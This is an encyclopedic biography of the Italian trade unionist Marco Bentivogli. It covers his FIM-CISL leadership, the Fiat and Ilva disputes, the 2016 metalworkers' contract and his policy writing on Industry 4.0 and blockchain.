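# Marco Bentivogli: from FIM-CISL metalworkers' leader to Base Italia

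## Italian unions and Bentivogli's rise to national office, up to 2014

Marco Bentivogli (born 1970) is an Italian trade unionist and commentator who led FIM-CISL, the metalworkers' federation of the CISL confederation, from November 2014 to July 2020. He now coordinates Base Italia, a political and policy association he founded. He has argued, from inside a factory workers' union, that workers do better to bargain over new technology than to resist it. He still works on the subject, and in Vicenza in June 2026, with slides headed *L'AI salverà la manifattura italiana?* ("Will AI save Italian manufacturing?"), he complained that firms adopt AI too slowly and that managers use it as an excuse for job cuts.

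### Three unions in one factory

Italy has three main trade union confederations. The CGIL is the largest and comes from the Communist and Socialist left, the CISL has Catholic roots, and the smaller UIL grew out of the secular centre-left. Each is made up of industry federations, including one for metal and engineering workers: FIOM in the CGIL, FIM in the CISL and UILM in the UIL. Employees of the same plant can join any of the three, and a large employer usually negotiates with all of them.

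Until 1948 FIOM organised metalworkers of all political affiliations. The CGIL split that year, and two new metalworkers' unions formed. Their representatives met in Milan on 30 March 1950 and founded FIM, according to an anniversary article by Bentivogli, reported by FIRSTonline (2020). Relations later improved, and in the 1970s the three metalworkers' federations worked through a joint body, the FLM, and came close to merging.

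Bargaining takes place at two levels. The national metalworkers' contract, which the unions and the employers' association Federmeccanica renew every few years, sets minimum pay and conditions for about 1.6 million workers. A company or plant agreement can then add to it, typically with bonuses tied to performance. According to *Trade unions split over metalworking sector agreement* (2010), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, the national contract of October 2009 raised minimum monthly pay by an average of €110 in three steps. It also raised a supplement for workers without a company agreement by €195 a year, because they were otherwise paid only the national minimum.

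This system did not require the three federations to sign together. When some sign a contract and another refuses, Italians call it a "separate agreement", and the 2009 contract was one.

### Why FIM and FIOM split

All three federations had signed the previous national contract, in January 2008. The dispute began between their parent confederations in April 2009, when the CISL and the UIL agreed new bargaining rules with Confindustria, the main employers' confederation, and the CGIL rejected them. FIM and UILM then negotiated the October contract under those rules. FIOM, the largest of the three federations, refused to sign, held two national strikes within a month and demanded a referendum. It argued that the 2008 contract was still valid because the workers had voted for it.

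Fiat turned this quarrel into a split. In April 2010 the carmaker presented a plan to roughly double its Italian output by 2014, and in return it asked for more flexible work, including 18 shifts a week. Management warned that the investment would go abroad if the plan failed. The first test was the Pomigliano d'Arco plant near Naples, which used 14% of its capacity in 2009, according to Eurofound's *Shift in Fiat's bargaining strategy sparks debate* (2011). Fiat offered to move production of its Panda there from Poland. A FIRSTonline retrospective sympathetic to the company put the investment at more than €700 million. The draft agreement introduced new shifts, stricter rules on absence and a "responsibility clause" that set sanctions for unions that broke the agreement. FIOM read the clause as a ban on strikes.

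FIM and UILM signed the agreement in June 2010. Blitz Quotidiano reported that FIOM called the text illegitimate and "blackmail", while the other unions called FIOM's stand unreasonable. A FIOM spokesman explained the objection to Just Auto, a trade publication, saying the plant would stay open if the workers voted yes and close if they voted no. On 22 June, 63% of voters said yes, with turnout near 95%.

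That result was less conclusive than either side wanted. A clear majority preferred the new terms to the risk of losing the plant, and a union that ignores such a majority should explain why. But the company set the choice on the ballot, and FIOM argued, more fundamentally, that a vote held under the threat of closure cannot remove an individual's right to strike. FIM gave a practical answer when it and UILM defended a related change to the national contract that autumn, describing company-level deals as another way to protect jobs and manage crises.

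Eurofound's *Fiom workers strike over opt-out clause* (2011) describes the change, which was an opt-out clause. From September 2010 a company could depart from parts of the national contract, either to support growth and employment or to cope with a crisis. It could not change minimum pay or inalienable rights. Each opt-out agreement had to state its aims, its duration and the clauses it set aside. The national signatories had to approve it, though their silence counted as approval.

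The clause was meant largely for Fiat, but Fiat did not use it. Its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, doubted that he could enforce the Pomigliano deal without FIOM's agreement, so the company set up new firms for its plants, kept them out of the employers' association and gave them their own contracts in place of the national one. FIOM refused to sign these contracts and therefore lost the right to official representatives in the plants. Article 19 of the Workers' Statute of 1970, as a referendum had amended it in 1995, reserved that right for unions that had signed a contract in force at the workplace.

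Workers at Mirafiori, Fiat's historic factory in Turin, accepted similar terms in January 2011, with only 54% in favour. At the former Bertone works in Grugliasco, where no one had built a car since 2006, FIOM's own plant representatives defied their national leaders and backed the deal, and 88% of voters approved it, according to Eurofound's *Recent developments in Fiat's industrial relations* (2011). In December 2011 FIM, UILM and two smaller unions signed a contract covering the whole group, about 86,000 people. According to Eurofound's *Fiat leaves Confindustria and signs new company agreement* (2012), employees got a one-off €600, better-paid Saturday overtime and larger pension contributions. In return, their breaks fell from 40 minutes to 30, with pay for the difference, and the overtime that management could impose rose from 40 hours to 120. If a union failed to honour the contract,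 Fiat would stop collecting its members' dues and withdraw some of its paid time off for union work.

The courts ruled partly for each side. In July 2011 a Turin labour court upheld the Pomigliano agreement, which FIM had signed without FIOM, but held that shutting FIOM out of the plant was anti-union conduct. In judgment 231 of 2013, the Constitutional Court ruled that a union which had taken part in negotiations could have workplace representatives even if it had refused to sign, so Fiat could not exclude FIOM on that ground.

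The division also spread to the shipbuilder Fincantieri, where FIM and UILM signed a reorganisation plan without FIOM in December 2011, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The three confederations had tried to repair relations that June with a joint accord on how to measure each union's support and when a majority agreement binds everyone. In January 2014 FIOM's central committee asked the CGIL to withdraw its signature from a later text on representation. The motion, which Fiom-Cgil (2014) published, won 106 votes, against 14 for a rival motion.

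Pierre Carniti, who had led FIM in the early 1970s and later the CISL, disapproved of signing separate agreements. During an early round of them, he told Bentivogli that unity had to come first. Bentivogli replied that Carniti himself had broken that unity in the 1980s, over the indexation of wages to prices, and had won. Bentivogli recounted this after Carniti's death in 2018 in a tribute, *Senza paura di niente e nessuno*, reprinted in the labour-studies newsletter Bollettino ADAPT, and admitted that Carniti had not taken the reminder well.

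### From casual jobs to the national secretariat

Carniti was also a family acquaintance. Bentivogli's father, Franco, rose through FIM in Treviso, joined its national secretariat in 1970 and succeeded Carniti as general secretary in July 1974, when Carniti moved to the CISL's leadership. Franco Bentivogli (2018) recounts the succession in *Pierre Carniti, l'altra politica*. Press profiles of Marco tend to mention his father's career. The labour news site Il diario del lavoro (2024) called him a *figlio d'arte*, a child who follows a parent's trade, and added that he had a difficult character and a large following in FIM. Franco had left the post of general secretary in 1983, more than ten years before Marco's first union work.

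Bentivogli's own CV of 2022, available online as the Ministero dell'Interno's *Marco Bentivogli*, is the fullest source for his early career. He earned a technical diploma in computing in Rome in 1989. Between 1988 and 1993 he worked at a McDonald's and as a motorcycle courier, removals porter, water-meter reader and builder's labourer. He notes that only some of these jobs came with a proper contract.

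In his CV, Bentivogli dates his union work from 1994, when he founded a Metalworkers Youth Network. In his 2020 resignation letter, which FIRSTonline quoted at length, he says he became a FIM activist in 1995. The difference may only reflect what he counts as a beginning, but the letter is hard to reconcile, at least for the first year, with his claim in the CV that he was on the negotiating team for every national metalworkers' contract from 1994 onwards. In 1997, again by his own account, he signed a new agreement on apprenticeships in the metal industry and sat on a national commission for vocational training. He later brought this early interest in training into the national contract.

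Bentivogli then held a series of local posts, as is normal early in a union career. He lists himself as a FIM secretary in Bologna in 1999, in Ancona in 2001 and for the whole of Marche, Ancona's region, in 2002. From 2005 to September 2008 he also sat on the board of a joint union-employer body for the region's small craft firms. A festival biography, Taobuk's *Marco Bentivogli*, gives the same two cities in the same order and describes him as a former national head of FIM's young members. It dates his provincial posts "between 1998 and 2008" and omits the regional one. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, so this is only weak confirmation of his list. The outline is plausible and nothing contradicts it, but the exact years before 2008 come mainly from his own account.

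The evidence is much firmer from 2008, when Bentivogli joined FIM's national secretariat. He was responsible for steel, electromechanical engineering, aerospace and defence, the state-controlled group Finmeccanica, and renewable energy. According to Fim-Cisl's (2025) obituary of Cosmano "Nino" Spagnolo, a national secretary from 1999 to 2008, Spagnolo had been responsible for three of those fields, so the timing suggests that Bentivogli took over much of his work. The list does not include cars, and nothing in Bentivogli's CV suggests that he ran the talks at Pomigliano or Mirafiori, although he belonged to the leadership that signed the Fiat agreements and he defended FIM's general line.

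Newspapers often quoted Bentivogli in these years. Around the end of 2009, at a union meeting in Trieste, he attacked FIOM for cancelling a "solidarity pact" that underpinned the elected workplace councils, known as RSUs. Blitz Quotidiano reported his warning that without the councils, workers would lose a source of strength against their employers. He also said that FIOM talked only of a referendum because it could not fault the substance of the new national contract. This combative statement of FIM's case did not address FIOM's argument that the 1.6 million people covered by the contract should approve it by vote.

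In his own sectors, though, the federations still worked together. The American aluminium producer Alcoa had announced that it wanted to leave Italy, where it had plants at Portovesme in Sardinia and Fusina near Venice. After a seven-month dispute, FIM, FIOM and UILM signed a joint plan with the company in 2010 that kept both plants open and ruled out compulsory redundancies. Blitz Quotidiano reported that Bentivogli announced the plan and called it a historic result. It did not last, and in September 2012 Alcoa workers marched in Rome again and, on the way home, occupied their ferry in the port of Olbia for two hours. This time the unions had refused to sign what the ministry and the Sardinian authorities proposed. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Bentivogli described the workers' disappointment and called for a step towards a solution.

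Bentivogli made a more technical case in the autumn of 2011, during a dispute at Finmeccanica's aircraft companies. Management proposed to close or move several sites, including Venice, and to base the companies' future on two new programmes. *Alenia-Aermacchi, prosegue la mobilitazione del sindacato* (VareseNews, 2011) reported his criticisms of each programme. He argued that the regional airliner depended on an unsettled partnership with Russia and on Alenia, whose return on sales had more than halved since 2009, and that the unmanned military aircraft had neither a partner nor the necessary funding. He called the plan for Venice unacceptable and asked the company to withdraw it immediately. Although FIM had been willing to sign at Fiat, here it opposed management alongside FIOM.

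### The election of November 2014

The post of FIM general secretary opened up for Bentivogli as it had for his father, when the incumbent was promoted. Giuseppe Farina moved up to the CISL's national secretariat, where the confederation's leader, Annamaria Furlan, put him in charge of industrial bargaining and the South. A few days before the vote, the business supplement CorriereEconomia profiled Bentivogli in an article preserved in Bollettino ADAPT as *Il sindacato 2.0 di Bentivogli. Da giovedì alla Fim*. The article mentioned no rival and treated the outcome as settled.

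In the interview, Bentivogli, then 44, called for a radical reform of the unions. He said they had to change their "rites" and forms because their organisation was a poor copy of the 1970s model and left too many workers without representation. As evidence, he said that only about one young worker in ten belonged to a confederal union, and he wanted the unions to start again with the young. He spoke of a "union 2.0" that would combine the movement's best values with technology. The most concrete step planned was a merger the following spring with Femca, the CISL federation for chemicals, textiles and energy. It would have created an industrial union of more than 350,000 members, but it never took place.

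Maurizio Landini, who led FIOM and was Bentivogli's main competitor, favoured primaries for choosing union leaders. Bentivogli was more cautious. He said that primaries did not frighten him, but that in American unions they had helped people close to outside lobbies, and that FIM should develop its own young workplace representatives instead. His view was defensible, but it also suited a candidate whom the existing organisation had already chosen.

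FIM elected Bentivogli general secretary on 13 November 2014, according to a conference biography, 5G Italy's *Marco Bentivogli* (2018). This is consistent with a union press release from the next day, Fim-Cisl's *Bentivogli* (2014), which names him as the new general secretary. His first engagement was a meeting in Rome with the head of IndustriALL, the global federation of industrial unions. FIOM and UILM also attended, and the agenda included Alcoa.

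## Leading the metalworkers, 2014 to 2020

Bentivogli set out his plans for FIM at length in two reports. He presented the first in November 2015 at an organisational assembly, where an Italian union reviews its structure between congresses, and the second at the national congress of June 2017, which confirmed him in office. Both are partisan documents written to persuade delegates, but the second can serve as a check on the first because by then he had to account for what FIM had done.

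### What he wanted to change

Bentivogli (2015), in *Un nuovo inizio* ("A new beginning"), told the delegates that earlier attempts at union reform had all failed, too often because leaders had shaped them around the people in office. He thought the most dangerous habit in the movement was how easily officials accepted the gap between what they decided and what they did. He also complained that FIM used at most a tenth of the data it held on members, company accounts and disputes. Each year 23% to 25% of its members resigned or retired, so it had to recruit tens of thousands of people to keep its membership from falling. In its field, 92% of companies had fewer than 50 employees, which made them hard for a full-time official to reach.

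Bentivogli proposed to move people and money closer to the workplace. Secretariats at every level would shrink and posts would rotate. Delegates in larger plants would run more of the union's business, freeing officials to recruit in small firms. FIM already left 85.5% of each membership fee with its local branches, and he asked the CISL to guarantee local federations at least that share. He also wanted contracts to include some services for union members only, partly paid for by employers. This would give people a reason to join, though it fits poorly with a system in which a collective agreement normally covers everyone in the plant.

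Bentivogli followed a doctrine CISL had held since a 1953 conference at Ladispoli, that company agreements matter most. He wanted the national contract to guarantee basic pay and rules, and local bargaining to deal with working conditions and performance pay. Area-wide agreements would cover workers in very small firms, where no one negotiates. He also wanted far fewer national contracts. In 2015 he counted 712 across the Italian economy, and in *Relazione di Marco Bentivogli a nome della Segreteria Nazionale Fim Cisl* (Bentivogli, 2017) he put the figure at 812. Only eight of those contracts were in FIM's own industry, so the union could do little alone, and he called for a law on which employers' associations may sign.

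The congress report contains his sharpest criticism of the unions' culture. For too long, he wrote, "union" and "merit" had been opposites, because a false egalitarianism refused to distinguish those who work well from those who do not. He wanted unions to choose their own officials on merit too. He did not read this passage aloud, according to Corriere della Sera's *Più merito nei sindacati. L'affondo di Bentivogli* (2017), although he told the hall that a union must distinguish between people who work and people who cheat. His criteria for officials were less demanding than the word "merit" suggests, because only competence and concrete results measure ability, while the other two, a sense of belonging and agreement with the organisation's founding choices, measure loyalty.

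Bentivogli gave more space to workplace ballots, which FIOM had demanded in every dispute since 2009. He argued that a yes-or-no vote invites a reflexive answer to a complicated negotiation, and that leaders use it to avoid responsibility. He cited the appliance maker Zanussi, where workers voted down an agreement on pay and flexibility in 2000 and then asked FIM's delegates when the money would arrive. He accepted that unions should explain, listen and sometimes consult, but held that a company agreement signed by elected representatives binds everyone. He wanted the law to give elected bodies, deciding by majority, the sole right to represent a workforce. The Zanussi case shows only that some voters misunderstood the question, which could also happen in the election of a delegate.

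### What FIM carried out

FIM made the most progress on changes it could make on its own. In February 2015 its executive committee voted unanimously to make training compulsory for everyone who held a post in the union. By the 2017 congress, 7 of its 12 regions had cut their congress levels from three to two, and 24 of its 59 local and regional general secretaries were new. Bentivogli said that FIM was present in 25,453 companies, 2,835 more than in 2011. He conceded that the share of women among members and delegates had barely moved, and that migrants were joining faster than they were becoming delegates or leaders. The shared digital archive he had promised in 2015 was still under construction.

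The largest reform, a planned merger with the chemicals and textiles federation Femca, failed. Both federations had voted for it over four years, but Femca's assembly halted the process in October 2015. A month later, Bentivogli told his delegates that FIM was ready and that it would be embarrassing to throw the work away. By 2017 he was calling the merger a lost opportunity. According to him, Femca had said it was not ready and needed to reunite its ranks first. He said FIM had respected this, but he had found the attacks on FIM's leaders harder to understand. He also warned that the two unions might one day have to merge out of necessity, on worse terms.

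Bentivogli cited membership more often than any other result. FIM's membership rose 16.6%, from 190,118 in 2004 to 221,711 in 2014, while by his account FIOM lost 5.5% of its members and UILM 1.1%. Nearly all of that growth came before he took over. In 2017 he said membership had grown for twelve years in a row, but FIRSTonline gave the figure as 209,418 at the time of a later organisational assembly. If the two counts used the same method, the union had lost about 12,000 members since 2014. A shrinking industry may explain much of the loss, but the later figure makes it hard to credit his leadership with growth.

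### *Abbiamo rovinato l'Italia?*

In 2016 Bentivogli put the same case to a wider public in a book published by Castelvecchi. Its title means "Have we ruined Italy?" and its subtitle is about why no one can do without the union. He begins by partly accepting the common view that unions block change, then argues from disputes he had worked on. According to FIRSTonline, these included the Ilva and AST steelworks, Alcoa's aluminium plants and the merger of the appliance makers Whirlpool and Indesit. He proposes that unions study how work is organised and negotiate a share in company decisions.

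A second edition followed in June 2017, a few days after the congress. FIRSTonline, which recommended the book warmly, reported new material on automation and false news, and an attack on "income for all", which Bentivogli rejected in favour of work for all. Pierre Carniti contributed an afterword on unions and work, which he ended by urging Bentivogli and FIM to continue their renewal and not lose heart. He used to say much the same in private. In the tribute that Bollettino ADAPT reprinted, Bentivogli recalled that Carniti usually replied *e quindi?* ("so what?") when he complained about things that seemed both unacceptable and impossible to change.

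Carniti's public support was significant because he had disliked FIM's separate agreements. He gave it after FIM had signed a national contract together with FIOM, and Bentivogli named him among those who had praised it.

### The 2016 national contract

On 26 November 2016 FIM, FIOM and UILM signed the same national metalworkers' contract for the first time since January 2008. The talks with Federmeccanica had lasted 13 months and involved 20 hours of strikes. The unions had started with two sets of demands, one from FIM and UILM and one from FIOM, which Bentivogli called culturally distant. He told the congress that unions usually give up anything new in order to reunite, but that this time they had achieved both unity and something new. He shared the credit with Maurizio Landini of FIOM and Rocco Palombella of UILM. The journalist Dario Di Vico had nicknamed the three men the "Trio Metal".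 In December about 80% of the workers who voted approved the contract.

The main change concerned pay. Earlier contracts had fixed increases in advance. Under the new one, minimum pay rose each June, from 2017, by the previous year's inflation, as measured by Italy's statistics office. Workers could therefore no longer lose or gain from a wrong forecast. Prices had hardly moved in 2016, so the first increase was tiny. The national contract now did little more for wages than protect purchasing power, and any real increase had to come from company agreements, where bonuses would vary entirely with results.

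Bentivogli had asked for this division of labour in 2015. Its obvious weakness was that someone in a workshop with 15 employees and no company agreement got only inflation-linked pay rises. Bentivogli's answer was area-wide bargaining, but in June 2017 he was still complaining that Confindustria did not understand its purpose.

Part of the new money came as company welfare, meaning benefits such as shopping vouchers or help with school costs. Each employee was due €100 worth in 2017, €150 in 2018 and €200 in 2019. Within limits, neither employers nor workers pay tax or contributions on these benefits, so an employer can give more for the same outlay. But they are less useful to workers than wages, because they can be spent only on certain things and add nothing to the state pension. The contract also strengthened the industry's supplementary health fund, mètaSalute, and its pension fund,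 Cometa.

Bentivogli considered the individual right to training among the most innovative provisions. Companies had to offer each permanent employee 24 hours of training over three years, only about one working day a year. Employees whose company had organised nothing for them by the end of the second year could choose an outside course in a relevant subject, and the company had to contribute up to €300 towards its cost. Previously, a firm could spend its whole training budget on managers and specialists, and a machine operator had no individual claim on any of it.

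Bentivogli would be more fairly described as one of this right's authors than as its "father", as press profiles often call him. He had worked on training since the 1990s and campaigned for the clause more visibly than anyone else, but three unions signed it and the employers agreed to pay for it. In his congress report he wrote that the metalworkers had introduced it, without claiming it for himself. He also thanked a circle of academics for strengthening the union's expertise, among them Michele Tiraboschi and Francesco Seghezzi of ADAPT, a labour-studies centre, though he did not credit them with this clause.

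The contract also set up committees in large companies through which worker representatives could give an opinion on strategic decisions. Bentivogli acknowledged that the committees were only consultative.

Eight days after the signing, Italians rejected by a wide margin a constitutional reform that would have cut the powers of the Senate. FIM had supported the reform. Bentivogli defended that decision to the congress, saying FIM had judged the reform on its content. He said the union had stayed out of every party's campaigns and primaries, and had criticised the government behind the reform over tax.

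The joint contract did not end the differences with FIOM. As the next renewal approached, FIRSTonline reported that Bentivogli said "big divisions" would make a common list of demands difficult. He cited Venezuela as one example, saying that FIM regarded Nicolás Maduro as a dictator, not as a comrade who makes mistakes. He suggested that the unions first try a joint platform for small craft firms, since all of them were weakest there.

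### Fiat Chrysler

The carmaker, called Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) after its merger with Chrysler in 2014, stayed outside the national contract. FIM and UILM kept renewing the separate group contract they had first signed in 2011, and FIOM kept refusing to sign. From 2015 the group contract tied most new pay to plant efficiency and company results.

FIOM still held that the workers had accepted the company's terms under threat, and it could now add that the company had broken its 2010 promise to double Italian output. The company had abandoned that plan by 2012, and thousands of employees then spent long periods on state-funded layoff pay.

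Bentivogli replied that critics who spoke of blackmail had never seen a modern factory or read an agreement. He said FCA's Italian plants competed for work with the company's factories in Poland, Detroit and Brazil, and that FIM's agreements had protected jobs and raised wages. He pointed out that Ford had just announced 20,000 job cuts and Volkswagen 30,000, with little notice from the Italian press. He also claimed that FIM had persuaded Marchionne to stay at Pomigliano. His case is strong for Pomigliano, which got the Panda and later won a gold medal under World Class Manufacturing, the company's production system. It is weaker for the group as a whole, since no one can say how many jobs would have survived without the concessions.

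FIM had commissioned research on the production system, and Bentivogli reported that working time on the line had become "less porous", with fewer of the small pauses in which people recover, and that this caused new kinds of stress. The same research found that the work had become safer, more demanding and more interesting. He also thought FCA owed its workers more in return, namely a say in strategy and, for Pomigliano, premium cars as well as the Panda.

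The second request succeeded in November 2018, when FCA announced a €5 billion programme for its Italian plants up to 2021. FIRSTonline later reported that Bentivogli had announced investment in the Alfa Romeo Tonale, a premium model assigned to Pomigliano, and in a hybrid Panda. He called it "an important signal" and asked for investment in the other plants to continue. The company planned a new Maserati sports car for Modena from June 2020, which was supposed to gradually end the use of layoff pay there. FIM was still waiting for similar news about the Jeep Compass at Melfi. When there was talk of selling most of the group and keeping only Alfa Romeo and Maserati, Bentivogli called the idea industrial madness that would hit many Italian plants.

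### Ilva

The three federations ended up on the same side over the Ilva steelworks in Taranto, one of the largest in Europe. The plant had polluted the city for decades. After magistrates seized parts of it in 2012, the state put the plant under commissioners, who eventually chose the multinational ArcelorMittal as buyer. The unions then had to settle how many of the group's roughly 14,000 employees the new owner would take.

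In September 2018, FIM, FIOM and UILM signed an agreement under which ArcelorMittal would hire 10,700 people immediately, with no compulsory redundancies, and later offer jobs to those who remained with the commissioners. The company would also invest about €2.4 billion in production and environmental work. More than 90% of the workers who voted approved the agreement. Because FIOM had signed and the workforce had voted, neither of FIOM's usual objections applied.

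In 2019 Bentivogli warned that three things could bring the agreement down, FIRSTonline reported. The company was putting 1,400 workers on layoff pay with no clear end, prosecutors had ordered the shutdown of blast furnace 2, and the government was undecided about the "penal shield", which protected the managers from prosecution while they carried out the clean-up plan.

Parliament removed the shield that autumn, and in November ArcelorMittal gave notice that it would withdraw. This seemed to bear him out only in part, because the company still asked for 5,000 job cuts when the government offered to restore the protection, which suggests that weak demand for steel mattered at least as much as the loss of the shield. A settlement in March 2020 kept ArcelorMittal in Taranto for the time being. For residents, the shield also raised the question of who would answer for the damage to their health,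 and a union that defended it to save jobs was asking them to make a real sacrifice.

### Resignation and succession

Bentivogli resigned shortly before a meeting of FIM's general council due on 6 July 2020. In a letter to the council and to Annamaria Furlan, the CISL's general secretary, he called the decision "absolutely free". He wrote that he had just turned 50 and that, after 25 years in FIM, it was right to continue his commitment elsewhere and leave room for others. He asked his readers not to imagine regrets or conspiracies.

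FIRSTonline called Bentivogli the most brilliant trade unionist in Italy and accused the CISL's leaders of doing everything they could to boycott him. It speculated that they might even have put FIM under a commissioner, a step by which the confederation takes control of a federation from its elected leaders. The article quoted no one from the CISL in reply and gave no evidence for the charge.

But there had been friction, some of which Bentivogli had described himself. In January 2017 the CISL's executive put another federation under a commissioner. FIM objected, by Bentivogli's account only to the method, and the general council settled the matter unanimously later that month. At the congress in June, Bentivogli complained of people inside the CISL who encouraged a "witch-hunt" climate and wanted to close ranks against dissent, but in the same speech he confirmed his support for Furlan.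 This friction makes it plausible that poor relations with the confederation contributed to his leaving three years later, but it does not show that anyone forced him out.

On 13 July the general council elected Roberto Benaglia to succeed Bentivogli by a very large majority (VareseNews, *Roberto Benaglia nuovo segretario nazionale della Fim Cisl*, 2020). Furlan and her deputy, Luigi Sbarra, attended. Benaglia, aged 59, had led FIM in Lombardy until 2008, then worked for the CISL on bargaining policy and, from 2019, for its food and farm workers' federation. He thanked Bentivogli for his innovative leadership and for backing his candidacy.

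Benaglia took over during what he called the worst recession since the war, with many metalworkers on layoff pay and young people on fixed-term contracts already out of work. He immediately suggested meeting FIOM and UILM to prepare common proposals. Massimo Mascini later wrote in Il diario del lavoro's *Benaglia, addio alla Fim Cisl con due anni di anticipo* that Bentivogli had led the federation successfully. He credited Benaglia with making peace with FIOM, which he doubted had been easy, while working with the same colleagues who had served under Bentivogli.

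## Technology policy and books during the union years, 2016 to 2020

In September 2016, two months before the metalworkers signed their joint contract, Matteo Renzi's government presented Industry 4.0, a plan to get Italian firms to buy connected machines, robots and the software to run them. Bentivogli, who had talked of a "union 2.0" since before his election, now had a government programme on technology to debate.

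### What the Industry 4.0 plan paid for

The plan worked mainly through the tax system. Under its most generous measure, "hyper-amortisation", a company could deduct two and a half times the price of a qualifying machine from its taxable profits. This saved €360,000 over five years on a €1 million purchase, compared with €96,000 under the older incentive, according to Garbellini and Gaddi's *Italy*, a hostile but detailed account by an economist and a left-wing writer. They put the public money for innovation at €13 billion, which the government hoped would attract €24 billion of private investment between 2017 and 2020. The plan also provided €700 million for skills.

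Carlo Calenda, the minister for economic development, did not want the state to direct industry. In *Calenda*, an interview in Bollettino ADAPT, he said that €20 billion was available to companies and that it was up to them to invest. Garbellini and Gaddi objected that the government had attached no employment targets to the money. They added that if firms spent it on imported robots, the new jobs would be created abroad.

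The plan offered workers little directly, apart from a larger incentive for productivity bonuses and some support for school work placements, according to Bollettino ADAPT's *Il grande assente del piano Industry 4.0* ("The great absentee from the Industry 4.0 plan"). Francesco Seghezzi of ADAPT recalled that Calenda had promised to develop the subject with the labour minister, but said little had come of it by then. Bentivogli pointed to the metalworkers' right to training and called the skills gap among Italian workers "gigantic".

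A 2018 conference biography from 5G Italy calls Bentivogli the first trade unionist in Italy to face the digitalisation of industry, a claim that is hard to check and sounds like his own publicity. There is better evidence for a more modest role. FIM and ADAPT published a green paper on "competence centres", the hubs through which the government wanted to spread expertise in the new technologies. Bollettino ADAPT's *Industria 4.0 e conoscenza* reported that they would then discuss it with companies, universities and research centres. So FIM worked on the skills half of the plan after the government had launched it, and nothing suggests that Bentivogli helped design the tax breaks.

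### The robot tax and basic income

Before May Day 2017, Bentivogli told FIRSTonline that unions had to understand the new technologies and learn to govern them, so that innovation and employment could go together. He claimed that FIM's company agreements had already helped bring production back to Italy, in factories that now relied on such technology. He was extending to technology his argument about Fiat, that a union that negotiates at least has a say in shifts, tasks and training. Such negotiation helps little in the small firms that made up most of FIM's sector.

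In the same interview he rejected a tax on robots as "adventurous and improbable". Bill Gates had made the best-known case for one that February. When a machine replaces a worker, the state loses the tax and social contributions on the worker's wage. Gates argued that taxing the machine would recover some of the money, which could pay for retraining or care work, and would slow automation enough for people to adjust.

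Bentivogli did not fully argue his objection to a robot tax, but there are good reasons for it. A robot is hard to define for tax purposes, and Italy was then subsidising the machines that the tax would have penalised. But the loss of revenue that Gates raised remains a problem, and hyper-amortisation made it slightly worse, because wherever a subsidised machine replaced a worker, the state gave up tax on the company's profits as well as on the worker's lost wage.

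He put basic income in the same category, and proposed instead a general civil service for young people that would combine work with solidarity. Supporters of a basic income reply that an unconditional payment reaches people whom contracts and insurance miss, such as unpaid carers and those between short jobs. It also lets workers turn down the worst offers, which should matter to a trade unionist. The cost is a serious objection, as is the worry that governments would pay people off instead of helping them back to work. But Bentivogli did not distinguish a true basic income from the Five Star Movement's *reddito di cittadinanza* ("citizenship income"). That benefit, introduced in 2019, was means-tested and had job-search conditions, so his objection applied to it much less well.

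### The industrial plan with Calenda

*Un piano industriale per l'Italia delle competenze* ("An industrial plan for an Italy of skills"; Calenda and Bentivogli, 2018) set out a programme for the next government. The business daily Il Sole 24 Ore published it on 12 January, less than two months before a general election. Calenda and Bentivogli complained that the parties were competing over what to abolish, at the taxpayer's expense, and wanted to build on skills, business and work instead.

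They pointed out that only 29% of the Italian workforce had advanced digital skills, against an EU average of 37%, and that 8.3% of workers took part in training, against 18.8% in France and 29.6% in Sweden. They also repeated the popular claim that 65% of children starting school would do jobs nobody could yet describe, though no one has produced a solid study to support it. They wanted a right to training in every employment relationship and €400 million more a year for the higher technical institutes, which teach applied skills after secondary school. The institutes had about 9,000 students, and the plan called for at least 100,000 by 2020, an unlikely elevenfold increase in under three years.

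For companies, they proposed putting €2 billion into a state guarantee fund, which they estimated could back €50 billion of loans to small and medium-sized firms. They credited existing incentives with raising industrial investment by about 11% in 2017. Some of that rise was surely recovery, since they also said firms had cut investment by about a quarter during the crisis.

The section on work repeated Bentivogli's congress proposals on bargaining, including the national contract as a "framework of guarantees". It also proposed a legal minimum wage for sectors that collective bargaining did not cover. The minimum wage proposal was bold for a CISL leader because the confederation feared that a statutory minimum would undercut its contracts.

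The authors also admitted that whole industries would now regularly lose out to new technology and that the country had to look after "the defeated". They proposed a fund to retrain workers and convert firms displaced by innovation or globalisation, but did not say how large it should be. The programme also included a possible single operator for the broadband network and competitive tenders for beaches and motorways.

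The journalist Nunzia Penelope was delighted, and in Il diario del lavoro's *Dammi tre parole e ti ricostruisco l'Italia* she described the two men as "Martians" in their own camps and the possible basis of a future ruling class. She also thought Bentivogli was plainly aiming to lead the CISL but had very little chance. Bollettino ADAPT's *Politiche territoriali, le grandi assenti nel dibattito politico* was less enthusiastic. It agreed with most of the proposals but found them too modest for the technological upheaval ahead and criticised their lack of any regional policy.

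Garbellini and Gaddi objected to the partnership. They said that no minister and union secretary in the history of the Republic had written a political programme together before. They also thought a union should keep its distance from someone it has to bargain with, and Calenda negotiated with FIM over Ilva and many other crises. The criticism is fair, because a member whose factory was closing had reason to wonder whose side the general secretary was on, though nobody has shown that the friendship harmed metalworkers.

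They were less fair in reading the bargaining proposals as the end of the national contract, which the text keeps as a minimum guarantee. Their stronger argument was that the contract secures equal pay for equal work and protects people whose workplace has no union, because a more limited contract would do less of both.

According to Bentivogli's 5G Italy biography, the plan met with broad consensus. It was never tested, because after the March election the Five Star Movement and the League formed a government and Luigi Di Maio took over Calenda's ministry.

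### The blockchain manifesto

On 12 August 2018 Il Sole 24 Ore published another joint text, a manifesto on blockchain by Bentivogli and the technologist Massimo Chiriatti. A blockchain is a shared record held on many computers, with each new entry tied cryptographically to the earlier ones so that no participant can change it unnoticed. They called it "a new digital public good" and, according to 5G Italy's summary, wanted to extend its use to sustainability, work and new models of production.

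Chiriatti explained the idea to Kaufmann (2018) in *A Blockchain Manifesto*. Information is easy to copy and gains value as it spreads, so a common record could serve everyone who contributes to it. His main industrial example was the "Made in Italy" label. An auditor now has to collect information afterwards from every supplier, whereas a blockchain could track a fabric or a food from its origin. He acknowledged that someone still has to link the physical object to its digital entry, with a barcode or an electronic tag. That link is the scheme's weak point, since even a perfectly secure record can contain a false entry. He also said that firms should turn to blockchain last, and only where it adds value. He gave no example from employment.

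Two days later the economist Leonardo Becchetti supported them in the same newspaper. In *Perché la blockchain chiede un nuovo «patto sociale»*, Becchetti (2018) argued that people had not yet understood how much digital public goods would change the way we measure economic well-being. He was not a neutral judge, since he had signed a political appeal with Bentivogli that same year.

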